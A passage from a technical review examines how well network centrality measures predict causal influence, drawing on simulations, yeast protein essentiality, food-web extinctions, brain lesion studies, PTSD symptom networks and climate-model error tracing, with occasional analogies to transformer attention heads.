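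3. They drew 5,000 observations from each graph and estimated an undirected network with the graphical lasso. This method links two variables if they are still correlated after accounting for all the others.
4. They computed five centralities on the estimated network: degree, strength (the sum of a node's absolute link weights), closeness (based on distances to the other nodes), betweenness and eigenvector centrality.
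5. They correlated each centrality with the nodes' causal influence in the true graph.

They repeated this 500 times for every combination of type, size and density.

To measure a node's causal influence, they cut all its outgoing arrows and fed its children random values with the same distribution as the node's own. If $P$ is the joint distribution of all the variables before the cut and $P_S$ the distribution afterwards, the influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ:

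$$CE_{KL} = KL(P \,\Vert\, P_S) = \frac{1}{2}\left( \mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma_S^{-1}\Sigma\big] - \log\frac{|\Sigma|}{|\Sigma_S|} - n \right),$$

where $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_S$ are the two covariance matrices and $n$ is the number of nodes. A simpler measure, which adds up how far each child's expected value moves when the node's value rises by 1, led to the same results. Both measures count only a node's effects on its children. In a chain from A to B to C, A gets no extra credit for what B passes on to C, whereas reliance concerns the output at the end of the chain.

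The average rank correlation between centrality and influence was mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, but the middle 80 percent of individual runs ranged from −0.1 to 0.7. In graphs with 30 or more nodes, the correlation fell as density increased and eventually became negative. In most settings, the most central node was no more likely than a random one to be the most influential. Eigenvector centrality was the exception. In larger graphs, its correlation rose with density, and it found the most influential node more often.

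An undirected network cannot distinguish a first cause from a final effect. It also has links that the causal graph lacks, because two causes of the same effect become correlated once one controls for that effect. Dablander and Hinne suggest that these extra links raise the centrality of nodes at the end of the causal order. But the extra links join the causes, not the effect, so something else probably contributes. Suppose A affects B with a weight of 0.3 and all noise has a variance of 1. The partial correlation between A and B, which is the weight of their link, is 0.29. If A and B also both affect three other nodes with weights of 0.3, it drops to 0.02, because the shared effects create a negative association that almost cancels the direct one. Early causes share many effects in a dense graph, so the links between them can disappear, while the final effects keep their links.

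This cancellation requires mostly positive weights, which fits another of their results. When they drew the weights from a distribution with a mean of zero, the negative trend became pronounced only at 80 nodes. Eigenvector centrality also lost its steep positive correlation, so its success may not extend to networks with many negative effects.

Attention graphs record the direction of every edge, so part of this failure does not apply to them. It is more relevant to methods that discard direction, such as PR-XAI, which uses a two-way graph.

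### Scores derived from the process

Centrality can do much better when researchers derive it from the process they want to predict. For several processes, the key quantity is the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the matrix of connections, which is the factor by which the number of possible walks grows with each step. An epidemic, for example, can take off when the probability of infection exceeds roughly $1/\lambda$. Restrepo, Ott and Hunt, in *Characterizing the dynamical importance of network nodes and links* (2006), therefore defined a node's dynamical importance as the relative drop in $\lambda$ when someone removes the node:

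$$I_k = -\frac{\Delta\lambda_k}{\lambda} \approx \frac{v_k u_k}{v^{\top}u},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the right and left eigenvectors for $\lambda$. As in the formula of Ballester and colleagues, the two factors cover routes to and from the node.

In a star of one centre and four outer nodes, $\lambda$ is 2. Removing an outer node lowers it to 1.73, so that node's importance is 0.13, close to the approximation of 0.125. Removing the centre lowers $\lambda$ to 0, so its importance is 1. The approximation gives 0.5 for the centre because it assumes a large network that no single node dominates.

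In a university email network with 64,385 nodes, Restrepo and colleagues found many poorly connected nodes with far greater dynamical importance than some of the best connected. Low-degree nodes can matter this much when they connect hubs. In this network and two others, removing nodes in order of dynamical importance reduced the eigenvalue $\lambda$ faster than removing them by degree. These tests measured $\lambda$, not the size of simulated epidemics. Like plain eigenvector centrality, dynamical importance doesn't work on attention graphs.

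Klemm, Serrano and colleagues (2010), in *A measure of individual role in collective dynamics*, asked how much a node's starting state affects the final state of the whole system. For a linear process $\dot{x} = Mx$ whose largest eigenvalue is 0, the final state depends on the starting values only through

$$\sum_i c_i\, x_i(0),$$

where $c$ is the left eigenvector for that eigenvalue. They call $c_i$ the dynamical influence of node $i$. In a consensus process, it is the influence that Masuda and colleagues defined. For an epidemic exactly at its threshold in an undirected network, it is eigenvector centrality.

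They tested this score on nonlinear processes. In one test, they simulated a million epidemics starting from each of the 34 members of a karate club and recorded how many people each member's infection reached. In the other, they connected oscillators in the same pattern as the regions of a macaque's cortex, attached an outside signal to one region at a time, and measured how quickly the whole network followed it. The table shows rank correlations.

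| Score | Reach of an epidemic | Speed of driving the oscillators |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamical influence | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Degree (for the cortex, outgoing links divided by incoming) | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Shell index (how deep a node lies in the network's core) | 0.82 | −0.14 |
| Betweenness | 0.79 | −0.09 |

Betweenness worked well for the epidemic but not at all for the oscillators, so success on one process is little evidence of success on another. Even for the same epidemic, the best nodes for spreading an infection were not the best to vaccinate. Vaccinating the nodes with the highest degree or betweenness reduced outbreaks more than vaccinating those with the highest dynamical influence.

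### One network, different rules

In the voter model, nodes copy one another's opinions, and a small change in the rules can decide whether a node's degree affects its influence. In one version, a random node copies a random neighbour. In the other, the simulation picks a random link, and one of its two ends, also picked at random, copies the other. Klemm and colleagues show that influence is proportional to degree in the first version and equal for all nodes in the second. In the five-node star, the outer nodes together copy the centre four times as often as the centre copies them under the first version. The two rates are equal under the second, which cancels the centre's advantage.

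In *Dynamic patterns of information flow in complex networks*, Harush and Barzel (2017) compared six kinds of dynamics. They disturbed one node slightly, held another fixed so that it could not pass the signal on, and measured how much of the response elsewhere disappeared. Averaged over all disturbed nodes, this loss gives the fixed node's share of the flow. It measures the node's role in passing signals between other nodes, much as ablating an inner component of a transformer measures that component's role.

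In undirected networks, the average flow through a node was proportional to $S^{\omega}$, where $S$ is the total weight of its links and $\omega$ depends only on the dynamics. The last column of the table shows what this implies when one node has ten times the total link weight of another.

| Dynamics | $\omega$ | Flow relative to the other node |
|---|---|---|
| Population growth | 5/3 | 46 times |
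| Gene regulation, gradual response | 2/3 | 4.6 times |
| Epidemic with reinfection | 0 | Equal |
| Biochemical reactions | 0 | Equal |
| Species that benefit one another | −1 | One tenth |
| Gene regulation, steep response | −1 | One tenth |

The equations for the two versions of gene regulation differ only in an exponent. In the steep version, a gene with activity $x$ has an effect of $x^2/(1+x^2)$ on each of its targets, which levels off near 1 when $x$ is large. A hub receives many inputs, so its activity is high, and a small relative change in it makes almost no difference to its targets. At these levels, the same relative change in a gene ten times as active has about a hundredth of the effect on each target, and having ten times as many targets makes up for only part of that.

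### Why a hub can have less influence

Saturation is one way for a hub to lose influence, and its effects can also be short-lived. Quax, Apolloni and Sloot (2013), in *The diminishing role of hubs in dynamical processes on complex networks*, measured how long a network retains information about one unit's state at a given moment. Each unit repeatedly chooses a new state that depends on its neighbours' states and on chance. After one step, the information that the neighbours hold about a unit with $k$ links is

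$$I_1^k = U(k)\, k\, T(k),$$

where $T(k)$ is the average information in one neighbour and $U(k)$, between 0 and 1, corrects for neighbours that hold the same information. Quax and colleagues prove that $T(k)$ shrinks as $k$ grows, and that the total must eventually decline. For example, if each additional link reduced $T$ by 10 percent and the neighbours never overlapped, the total would peak at 9 or 10 links. A unit with 50 links would leave less information in its neighbours than a unit with one.

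The simulations used 6,000 Ising spins, units that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. The results supported the prediction that moderately connected units have the longest-lasting effects. The theory assumes a large network with almost no short loops.

van Elteren, Quax and Sloot (2022), in *Dynamic importance of network nodes is poorly predicted by static structural features*, turned to small networks with many loops. They simulated Ising spins on 16 random networks of ten nodes and on a network of depressive symptoms. They nudged one node towards a different state for a while, released it, and added up how far the nodes' state probabilities differed from normal until the effect faded. The node with the largest total is the driver node. Degree, closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality generally failed to identify it. A measure based on the information that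 each node shares with the whole network over time did better. Failing to find the top node is compatible with a moderate correlation over all nodes, so this result doesn't mean that centrality was uninformative.

Stronger interventions could also change which node was the driver. In one of their examples, the spins normally alternate between mostly up and mostly down. When van Elteren and colleagues fixed one node in a single state, the alternation stopped, so they were measuring the node's importance in a system that behaved differently. Zero ablation of an attention head carries a similar risk of measuring the head's importance in a model whose behavior has changed.

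Hubs did even worse in Wang and Yu (2026), in *Multidimensional dynamical centrality from Green functions in complex networks*. They simulated 200 oscillators that pull their neighbours towards the same rhythm. The Green function $G_{is}(t)$ is the response of node $i$ at time $t$ to a small push on node $s$ at time 0. They define the influence of $s$ as

$$I_s = \sum_{i\neq s} \frac{1}{N-1} \int_0^T G_{is}(t)^2\, dt ,$$

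where $N$ is the number of nodes and $T$ is long enough for the response to fade. Influence had a Pearson correlation of about −0.49 with degree and −0.71 with closeness.

The reason is that a hub's neighbours pull it back. An oscillator with 40 links returns to the common rhythm about ten times as fast as one with 4, so it has less time to move anything else. A simplified version of the model, with equal link strengths $K$ and no feedback from the neighbours, makes the trade-off explicit. If the pushed node has $k_s$ links and each neighbour has $k_i$, the neighbours' squared responses add up over time to

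$$k_s \cdot \frac{1}{2K k_i k_s (k_i + k_s)} = \frac{1}{2K k_i (k_i + k_s)} .$$

The number of neighbours cancels out, and what remains shrinks as $k_s$ grows. With $k_i = 8$, a node with 4 links affects its neighbours four times as much as a node with 40 links does.

This ranking depends partly on how Wang and Yu define influence. Squaring makes a few strong responses count for more than many weak ones. Without it, the total response of the direct neighbours in the simplified model would be the same for both nodes. The calculation also leaves out any shift that all the oscillators share, which excludes a push's permanent effect on the group. Wang and Yu gave the three best-connected nodes stronger links and a faster response, and slowed down the three least connected. In repeated simulations, the three modified hubs had 66 to 71 percent less influence than the average unmodified node, so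 they may account for some of the negative correlation. The result shows that a hub's influence can be brief and weak, but the correlation of −0.49 is not a general estimate of how degree relates to influence.

### Conditions under which centrality works

Centrality predicts influence best when effects spread roughly linearly. Klemm and colleagues derived their score from a linear approximation to an epidemic near its threshold, and it worked best there. Far below the threshold, infections rarely got past the first node's neighbours, and far above it they reached almost everyone. Degree was the better predictor in both cases. A node's importance can also change during an epidemic. When Harush and Barzel simulated a disease that leaves people immune, hubs carried most of the spread at first. Later they carried less than other nodes, because most hubs had already caught the disease. The same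 reversal happened in a simulation on a fixed network of 1,292 airports.

*Indetermination of networks structure from the dynamics perspective* (Asllani, Requião da Cunha and colleagues, 2019) shows that the relative speed of two processes can have a similar effect. The simulated infection grew within each node and also moved between nodes. When it moved much faster than it grew, it spread evenly before growing, so it hardly mattered where it began. When it moved much more slowly than it grew, only the distance from the starting point mattered. Scores based on a linear approximation of the full process did better than scores based on connections alone, but strong nonlinearity still caused errors.

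Another condition is that the weights are positive, because a central node with a negative connection can suppress an effect that its centrality suggests it promotes. The formula of Restrepo and colleagues implies that removing a negative link raises $\lambda$, provided the network has few such links. Harush and Barzel found a similar effect in a model of glycolysis, the reactions by which cells use glucose to make ATP, their main source of usable energy. Holding some molecules constant made ATP respond more strongly to a change in glucose, so those molecules normally dampen the response. In GPT-2 small, two of the heads in the indirect-object task likewise made the right answer less likely.

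Redundancy can reduce a node's importance even when every weight is positive. Harush and Barzel found that $\omega$ fell in networks with extreme clustering, where most of a node's neighbours are also connected to each other. Signals could bypass a hub through the resulting loops, so holding the hub constant blocked less of the flow. The decrease was small, and hubs kept their general role under each type of dynamics. Backup heads in a transformer can reduce a head's importance much more.

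Centrality also scores nodes one at a time, so it may not show which nodes have the largest effect together. Bi, Jiao and Zhou (2025), in *Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks*, tested 16 centralities on 80 real networks by simulating epidemics near the epidemic threshold. They first started an epidemic from each node separately and compared its average size with the node's centrality. The best predictors were LocalRank (which counts nodes within a few steps), subgraph centrality and Katz centrality. When they infected a set of top-ranked nodes together, the best measures were leverage centrality (which compares a node's degree with its neighbours' degrees), cycle ratio and collective influence. Collective influence had been the worst of all 16 for single nodes.

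The ranking of centralities for sets of 50 nodes had a Kendall correlation of −0.42 with the ranking for single nodes. In about seven out of ten pairs of centralities, the one that did better for single nodes did worse for sets. Bi and colleagues explain this by overlap. LocalRank and subgraph centrality give high scores to nodes that lie close together, so an epidemic that starts from all of them reaches many of the same nodes several times. The measures that did best for sets choose nodes that are farther apart. Distance alone is not enough, since one measure with widely scattered top nodes did poorly on both tasks. The centralities also differed less in performance for sets than for single nodes, perhaps partly because 24 of the networks had fewer than 200 nodes, so more than a quarter of their nodes were infected from the start.

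The best set of nodes may not include the best single node. In *Observing network dynamics through sentinel nodes*, MacLaren, Barzel and Masuda (2025) found this for the related task of choosing nodes whose average state best matches that of the whole network. In a social network of 62 dolphins, the best single node was not in the sets of two, three or four nodes they selected.

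## Real networks, from proteins to psychiatric symptoms

The rules of a real network are not known in advance. Researchers have to intervene to find out how one node affects another, for example by deleting a gene or treating an illness, and their map of the network may be wrong. Centrality has predicted the outcome of such interventions very well in some real systems and hardly at all in others. Much of the difference is explained by whether the links carry whatever causes the effect and whether the centrality score matches how that cause spreads through the network.

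### Essential proteins in yeast

Most yeast genes can be deleted one at a time without killing the cell. Biologists call the others essential, and use the same word for the proteins they encode. *Lethality and centrality in protein networks* (Jeong, Mason and colleagues, 2001) compared the results of single-gene deletions with a network of 1,870 yeast proteins and 2,240 physical interactions. About 21 percent of the proteins with five or fewer interactions were essential, compared with about 62 percent of those with more than 15.

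The deletions were real, which makes this one of the more direct tests of centrality. But the second group contains only about a dozen proteins. The reported correlation of 0.75 is also between the number of links and the proportion of proteins with that many links that are essential. This averaging hides most of the variation between individual proteins.

Jeong and colleagues suggested that highly connected proteins, or hubs, are essential because they hold the network together. He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, proposed an explanation in which the shape of the network plays no part. Suppose a small proportion $\alpha$ of interactions are essential, scattered at random, and a protein can also be essential for unrelated reasons, with probability $\beta$. A protein with $k$ links is then essential with probability

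$$P = 1 - (1-\alpha)^k (1-\beta).$$

Each link gives a protein another chance of being essential. To estimate $\alpha$, He and Zhang counted the interactions between two essential proteins. They found 807, compared with an average of 593 when they randomly rewired the network while keeping each protein's number of links. The excess, 2.9 percent of all interactions, is their estimate of $\alpha$. With a $\beta$ of 12.6 percent, the formula gives a 15 percent chance of being essential for a protein with one link and 35 percent for a protein with ten, and it matched the data over that range. Among proteins with no recorded interactions, 11.9 percent were essential, close to $\beta$. After accounting for the number of links, He and Zhang found that essential proteins had no higher betweenness or closeness than others.

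Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*, rejected both explanations after studying six versions of the yeast network. Removing the essential proteins broke up the network no more than removing other proteins with the same numbers of links, so holding the network together does not explain why hubs are essential. The lottery model implies that if two proteins do not interact, whether one is essential is independent of whether the other is. But in one network, 1,849 pairs did not interact but shared at least three partners, and in 1,135 of these pairs, both proteins were essential or neither was, compared with about 945 expected under the model.

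Zotenko and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to groups of proteins that work together, such as those that build ribosomes. If the cell needs the group's work, losing any member can be fatal. The members also have many links because they interact with one another. Hubs inside such groups were essential in 76 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the network, and hubs outside them in 13 to 35 percent. Part of this gap arises because the method selects groups that are rich in essential proteins. When the researchers reassigned essentiality at random among proteins with similar numbers of links and repeated the selection, the figures were 62 to 70 percent inside and 25 to 51 percent outside. The gap in the real data was wider, which supports their explanation.

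On either of the later accounts, the lethal effect does not spread along the links. Degree is a marker, either of how many chances a protein has to take part in something vital or of its membership in a vital group. As a predictor for individual proteins, it is modest. Zotenko and colleagues also tested four other centralities, and the best of them had a Kendall correlation with essentiality of 0.16 to 0.26 in five of the networks. Degree did somewhat better. (With a yes-or-no outcome, this correlation cannot reach 1. If a fifth of proteins are essential, the ceiling is about 0.57.)

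The best score for identifying essential proteins also depends on the data. *Subgraph Centrality in Complex Networks* reports that a score based on walks that return to their starting point ranked more essential proteins near the top than degree did, but degree beat that score in Zotenko and colleagues' networks. In their sixth network, which came from a single type of laboratory screen and had only 400 proteins, essentiality was only weakly related to degree. Essential proteins may also have more recorded links because biologists have studied them more closely. This bias cannot fully explain the relationship between degree and essentiality, which also appears in a network built only from large-scale experiments that did not single out particular proteins.

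### Food webs

The links in a food web do carry what the nodes need. In *Googling Food Webs*, Allesina and Pascual (2009) adapted PageRank to rank species by how many further extinctions their loss would cause. Each predator divides its importance equally among its prey, and a species' score depends on what it receives. Nutrients cannot jump between species at random, so they dropped PageRank's random jumps and added a node for the environment, which feeds the plants and receives dead matter from every species.

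Suppose six insects in a food web eat the same plant, and each also eats two other plants. In the same web, one fish eats only a certain shrimp, and four predators eat only that fish. Each species starts with an importance of 1, and its total importance is divided equally among the species it eats. The plant gets a third of a point from each insect, which brings it to 3. The fish gets 4 points from its predators, which brings it to 5, and the shrimp gets those 5 points and has 6. Losing the shrimp would starve the fish and its four predators, while the insects could survive without the plant because they eat others. Degree still ranks the plant far higher, because six species eat it and only one eats the shrimp.

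Allesina and Pascual tested the score on 12 published food webs with 25 to 124 species. They removed the top-ranked species, deleted every species left without food, recalculated the scores and repeated this until no species remained. They plotted the proportion of species lost against the proportion removed. The area under this curve is 1 if the first removal destroys the whole web and about 0.5 if no removal causes further losses. As a benchmark, they used a genetic algorithm, which searches for the most destructive order by trial and error.

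| Order of removal | Average area | Webs where it matched the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.78 | 0 of 12 |
| Degree | 0.80 | 0 of 12 |
| Betweenness | 0.83 | 1 of 12 |
| PageRank-like score | 0.95 | 11 of 12 |
| The same, without redundant links | 0.95 | 12 of 12 |

The areas assume that ties are broken in the best possible way, which favors scores that produce many ties. Even so, the PageRank-like score clearly did better than the others. Allesina and Pascual explain this by showing that, in a food web at equilibrium, the score estimates how much matter flows through each species. The estimate is exact if the links record how much of each prey a predator eats. Recalculating the scores after every removal also accounts for redundancy, because when a predator loses one of its two prey species, the remaining one receives all the importance that the predator passes on.

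The extinctions, however, were computed rather than observed. The extinction rule used the same links as the score, so the test could not reveal a missing link or an effect other than starvation. Allesina and Pascual regard their extinctions as a minimum, because changes in population size could cause more. They also argue that field data already include the alternative prey predators might switch to. But the drought experiment in *Network rewiring conserves the topology of drought-impaired food webs* illustrates that real webs can still change under stress.

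Choosing which species to protect is a different problem. *Using food-web theory to conserve ecosystems* (McDonald-Madden, Sabbadin and colleagues, 2016) compared common indices of species importance with optimized management plans. It found that relying on the indices could lead to significantly more extinctions than necessary.

### Hub regions in the brain

*Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (2014) predicts that damage to a hub region will affect behaviour more widely than damage to a peripheral one. Researchers cannot remove regions from people's brains at will, so they mostly test such predictions in simulations. In *Dynamical signatures of structural connectivity damage to a model of the brain* (2016), simulated lesions had the largest effects in a small set of highly connected regions, particularly near the midline. The paper also raises the question of whether removing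 a hub does more than removing scattered links of the same total weight. If it doesn't, knowing the hub's position in the network doesn't help predict the damage once the total weight of its connections is known.

Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks*, ran a far larger test. They simulated activity on a map of human brain connections, silenced regions in about 7 billion combinations, and calculated the Shapley value of each region for the activity of every other. They then compared these influences with several theories of how signals travel:

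- Communicability adds up all the routes between two regions and discounts long ones steeply. It explained 88 percent of the variation in influence.
- A spatial autoregressive model also covers all routes but discounts long ones less. With its discount fitted to the results, it explained 99.7 percent.
- Efficiency along the shortest path had a more complicated, nonlinear relationship with influence.

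Standard centralities also had moderate to strong rank correlations with a region's total influence. The main simulation was linear, which helps explain the near-perfect fit, because in a linear network a suitable sum over routes gives the exact effect. But the influences hardly changed when the researchers used a nonlinear model or one with oscillating regions, so the result does not depend on strict linearity.

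The correlation between the best score and influence depends on the network. It was only 0.21 in a map of the mouse brain, where links have a direction, but 0.92 in a smaller macaque network. The autoregressive score comes from a covariance matrix, which is symmetric, so it gives region A's influence on B the same value as B's influence on A. This could explain part of the low correlation in mice, although the macaque network is also directed. Fakhar and colleagues leave the effects of size, density and direction to future work.

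*Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks* (2022) studies artificial networks whose internal connections stay fixed during training. In a well-tuned network, the nodes' influence on one another depended little on the wiring, while in a badly tuned network with the same wiring, the connections determined it. A structural score could therefore be least informative in the networks that work best.

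Another of these studies shows how single lesions can mislead. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, trained a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, then removed its neurons and links, first one at a time and then in combinations. Removing neuron 0 had almost no effect on the score, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. Fakhar and Hilgetag trace the neuron's importance to self-inhibition. Without that restraint, it probably disrupts the other neurons, whereas deleting it also removes the disruption. Averaged over many combinations of lesions, neuron 0 was the most important of all. A centrality score that ranked it first would have failed a test based on removing single neurons.

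Something similar happens in animals and people. In the Sprague effect, a second brain lesion partly or fully restores an ability that the first one destroyed. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* therefore applies the multiple-lesion method to stroke patients, dividing the brain into 150 areas and a remainder. Recording activity cannot replace lesion tests. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* reports that in artificial networks, a unit's activity may be a poor indicator of its causal contribution.

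### Symptoms of post-traumatic stress

Some psychologists regard a mental disorder as a network of symptoms that cause one another. Poor sleep, for example, could harm concentration and make a person irritable. According to the centrality hypothesis, treating the most central symptom should then relieve the others. Spiller, Levi and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the centrality hypothesis in cross-sectional between-subject networks*, tested this with data from 710 male veterans who had completed treatment for combat-related post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD):

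1. They estimated a network of 17 symptoms from the patients' ratings before treatment, using the graphical lasso, as Dablander and Hinne had.
2. They computed three centralities: strength, expected influence (the same as strength, except that negative weights stay negative) and predictability (how much of a symptom's variation its neighbours explain).
3. For each symptom, they correlated its change during treatment with the total change in all the others.
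4. They correlated the centralities with the results of step 3.

They did the same for each symptom's average severity and the proportion of patients without it, neither of which requires a network. They also repeated every analysis leaving out amnesia for parts of the trauma, which is known to behave differently from other PTSD symptoms.

| Predictor | Clinicians' ratings | Without amnesia | Patients' ratings | Without amnesia |
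|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0.24 | −0.09 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| Predictability | 0.44 | −0.05 | 0.45 | −0.04 |
| Expected influence | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Average severity | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Infrequency | −0.86 | −0.69 | −0.84 | −0.61 |

Expected influence was the only centrality with a statistically significant correlation, and that correlation depended on one unusual symptom. Both simple properties had stronger correlations, which remained significant when that symptom was excluded. The reason may be that a symptom few patients have cannot improve much, so its change cannot track changes in the other symptoms. If so, severity could predict the association without causing it.

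The study cannot rule out a moderate role for centrality. With 16 symptoms, the 95 percent interval for expected influence in the clinicians' ratings runs from −0.29 to 0.66. Spiller and colleagues calculate that detecting a medium-sized correlation reliably would take 64 symptoms, more than most questionnaires contain. They also review three earlier studies with the same design, which found some positive correlations, but not for the same centralities. In one of them, on social anxiety, the result did not hold for three other questionnaires.

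A more basic problem is that the treatments did not target individual symptoms. The patients received various kinds of psychotherapy or medication, which may have improved many symptoms at once. A symptom that improves along with the others may be their effect rather than their cause, so even a high correlation would not have shown that central symptoms drive the disorder. Spiller and colleagues knew of no study that had compared a treatment aimed at central symptoms with one aimed at peripheral symptoms.

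The links also match the hypothesis poorly because they describe differences between patients, while the hypothesis is about causes within one patient over time. They have no direction either, which is partly why centrality did badly in Dablander and Hinne's simulations. The network changed during treatment, so the scores described a structure that no longer held by the end.

### Tracing errors in a climate model

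Software is the closest of these cases to a neural network, because its graph describes a computation. The Community Earth System Model, which simulates the climate, has about 1.5 million lines of code. Moving it to a new computer can change its results, and finding the cause of one such change took a team of experts several months. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to narrow the search.

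They turned the code into a graph of about 100,000 variables, with an edge from one variable to another if the program uses the first to calculate the second. Their method then works in five steps:

1. Find the output variables that the discrepancy affects most.
2. Keep only the variables on the shortest paths that lead to those outputs, usually about 4,000.
3. Divide them into communities of closely connected variables.
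4. In each community, select the ten variables with the highest eigenvector centrality, calculated from incoming edges.
5. Compare the values of the selected variables in a normal run and a faulty one. If some differ, keep only what feeds into those. If none differ, discard everything that feeds into the selected variables. Then return to step 3.

A high score here marks a place where errors are likely to arrive, not where they begin. The central variables serve as sensors.

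Milroy and colleagues simulated step 5 and left sampling values from the running model to future work. They knew where each error was, so they checked whether a path led from it to the selected variables and, if one did, assumed that the values would differ. The simulated searches had mixed success. After the researchers replaced the random number generator, no path led from the affected variables to the ten most central ones in their community, so the search had to work by elimination and got close to the error in the second round. After they changed a coefficient in a formula for water vapour, the error would have changed the selected variables immediately, but the remaining graph was so densely connected that the search could not narrow it further.

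In another case they could compare the ranking with values from real runs of part of the code. Some processors can multiply and add in a single instruction, which rounds the result once instead of twice and so changes the last digits. Runs of the cloud physics code with and without AVX2, a set of instructions that includes this one, showed clear differences in 42 variables. Five of them were in the graph from step 2, and four of those five were among the 15 most central variables in their community. A random choice of 15 from the graph's 4,159 variables would rarely include even one of the five.

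The best evidence comes from an intervention on the full model. Milroy and colleagues grouped the variables into the program's 561 modules, ranked the modules by centrality and turned off AVX2 in the top 50. They then measured how often the output failed a test of consistency with accepted runs.

| Where AVX2 was turned off | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 92% |
| The 50 largest modules | 86% |
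| 50 random modules (average of 10 sets) | 83% |
| The 50 most central modules | 8% |
| Everywhere | 2% |

Turning off the instructions in 9 percent of the modules produced 93 percent of the possible improvement, far more than in either control. This is the clearest success for centrality in any of these systems, but it may depend on very few modules. The cloud-physics module was already known to cause failures. A random set of 50 would include any given module about one time in 11. If one module outside the 50 largest were responsible for all the improvement, random sets would have an average failure rate of about 85 percent, close to the measured 83. Turning off AVX2 in the cloud-physics module alone, and then in only the other 49 central modules, would show whether the ranking as a whole is informative.

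### What the links carry

The edges in the climate model carry numbers, so a rounding difference in one variable passes to the variables calculated from it. The graph does not record what the program does with those numbers. Milroy and colleagues note that linear and exponential relationships look the same in it. Similarly, an attention weight does not show what the head does to the content it copies. This omission mattered little for finding errors, because that only required knowing whether a difference would reach the output, and small rounding differences seldom cancel exactly. Reliance also depends on how large the difference is when it reaches the output, and the operations missing from the graph can change its size.

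An analysis needs a suitable score as well as suitable links. All the scores for food webs used the same feeding relationships, but closeness and betweenness are based only on shortest paths, while food reaches a predator by every available route. In the yeast networks, counting links did as well as any more elaborate score. A better account of routes could not help much there, because the effect of a deletion does not appear to travel along them.

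The studies also differ in whether they measured the outcome independently of the network. Allesina and Pascual computed extinctions from the same links they had used for the score, and Fakhar and colleagues simulated brain activity on the connections they were testing. A wrong or missing link would have affected both the score and the outcome, so comparing the two was unlikely to reveal the error. The outcomes of the yeast deletions, the PTSD treatments and the climate-model runs did not come from the graph, so errors in the graph could have weakened the match. Of these three, only the climate model, whose graph came directly from the code that ran, gave a result as strong as those of the first two studies.
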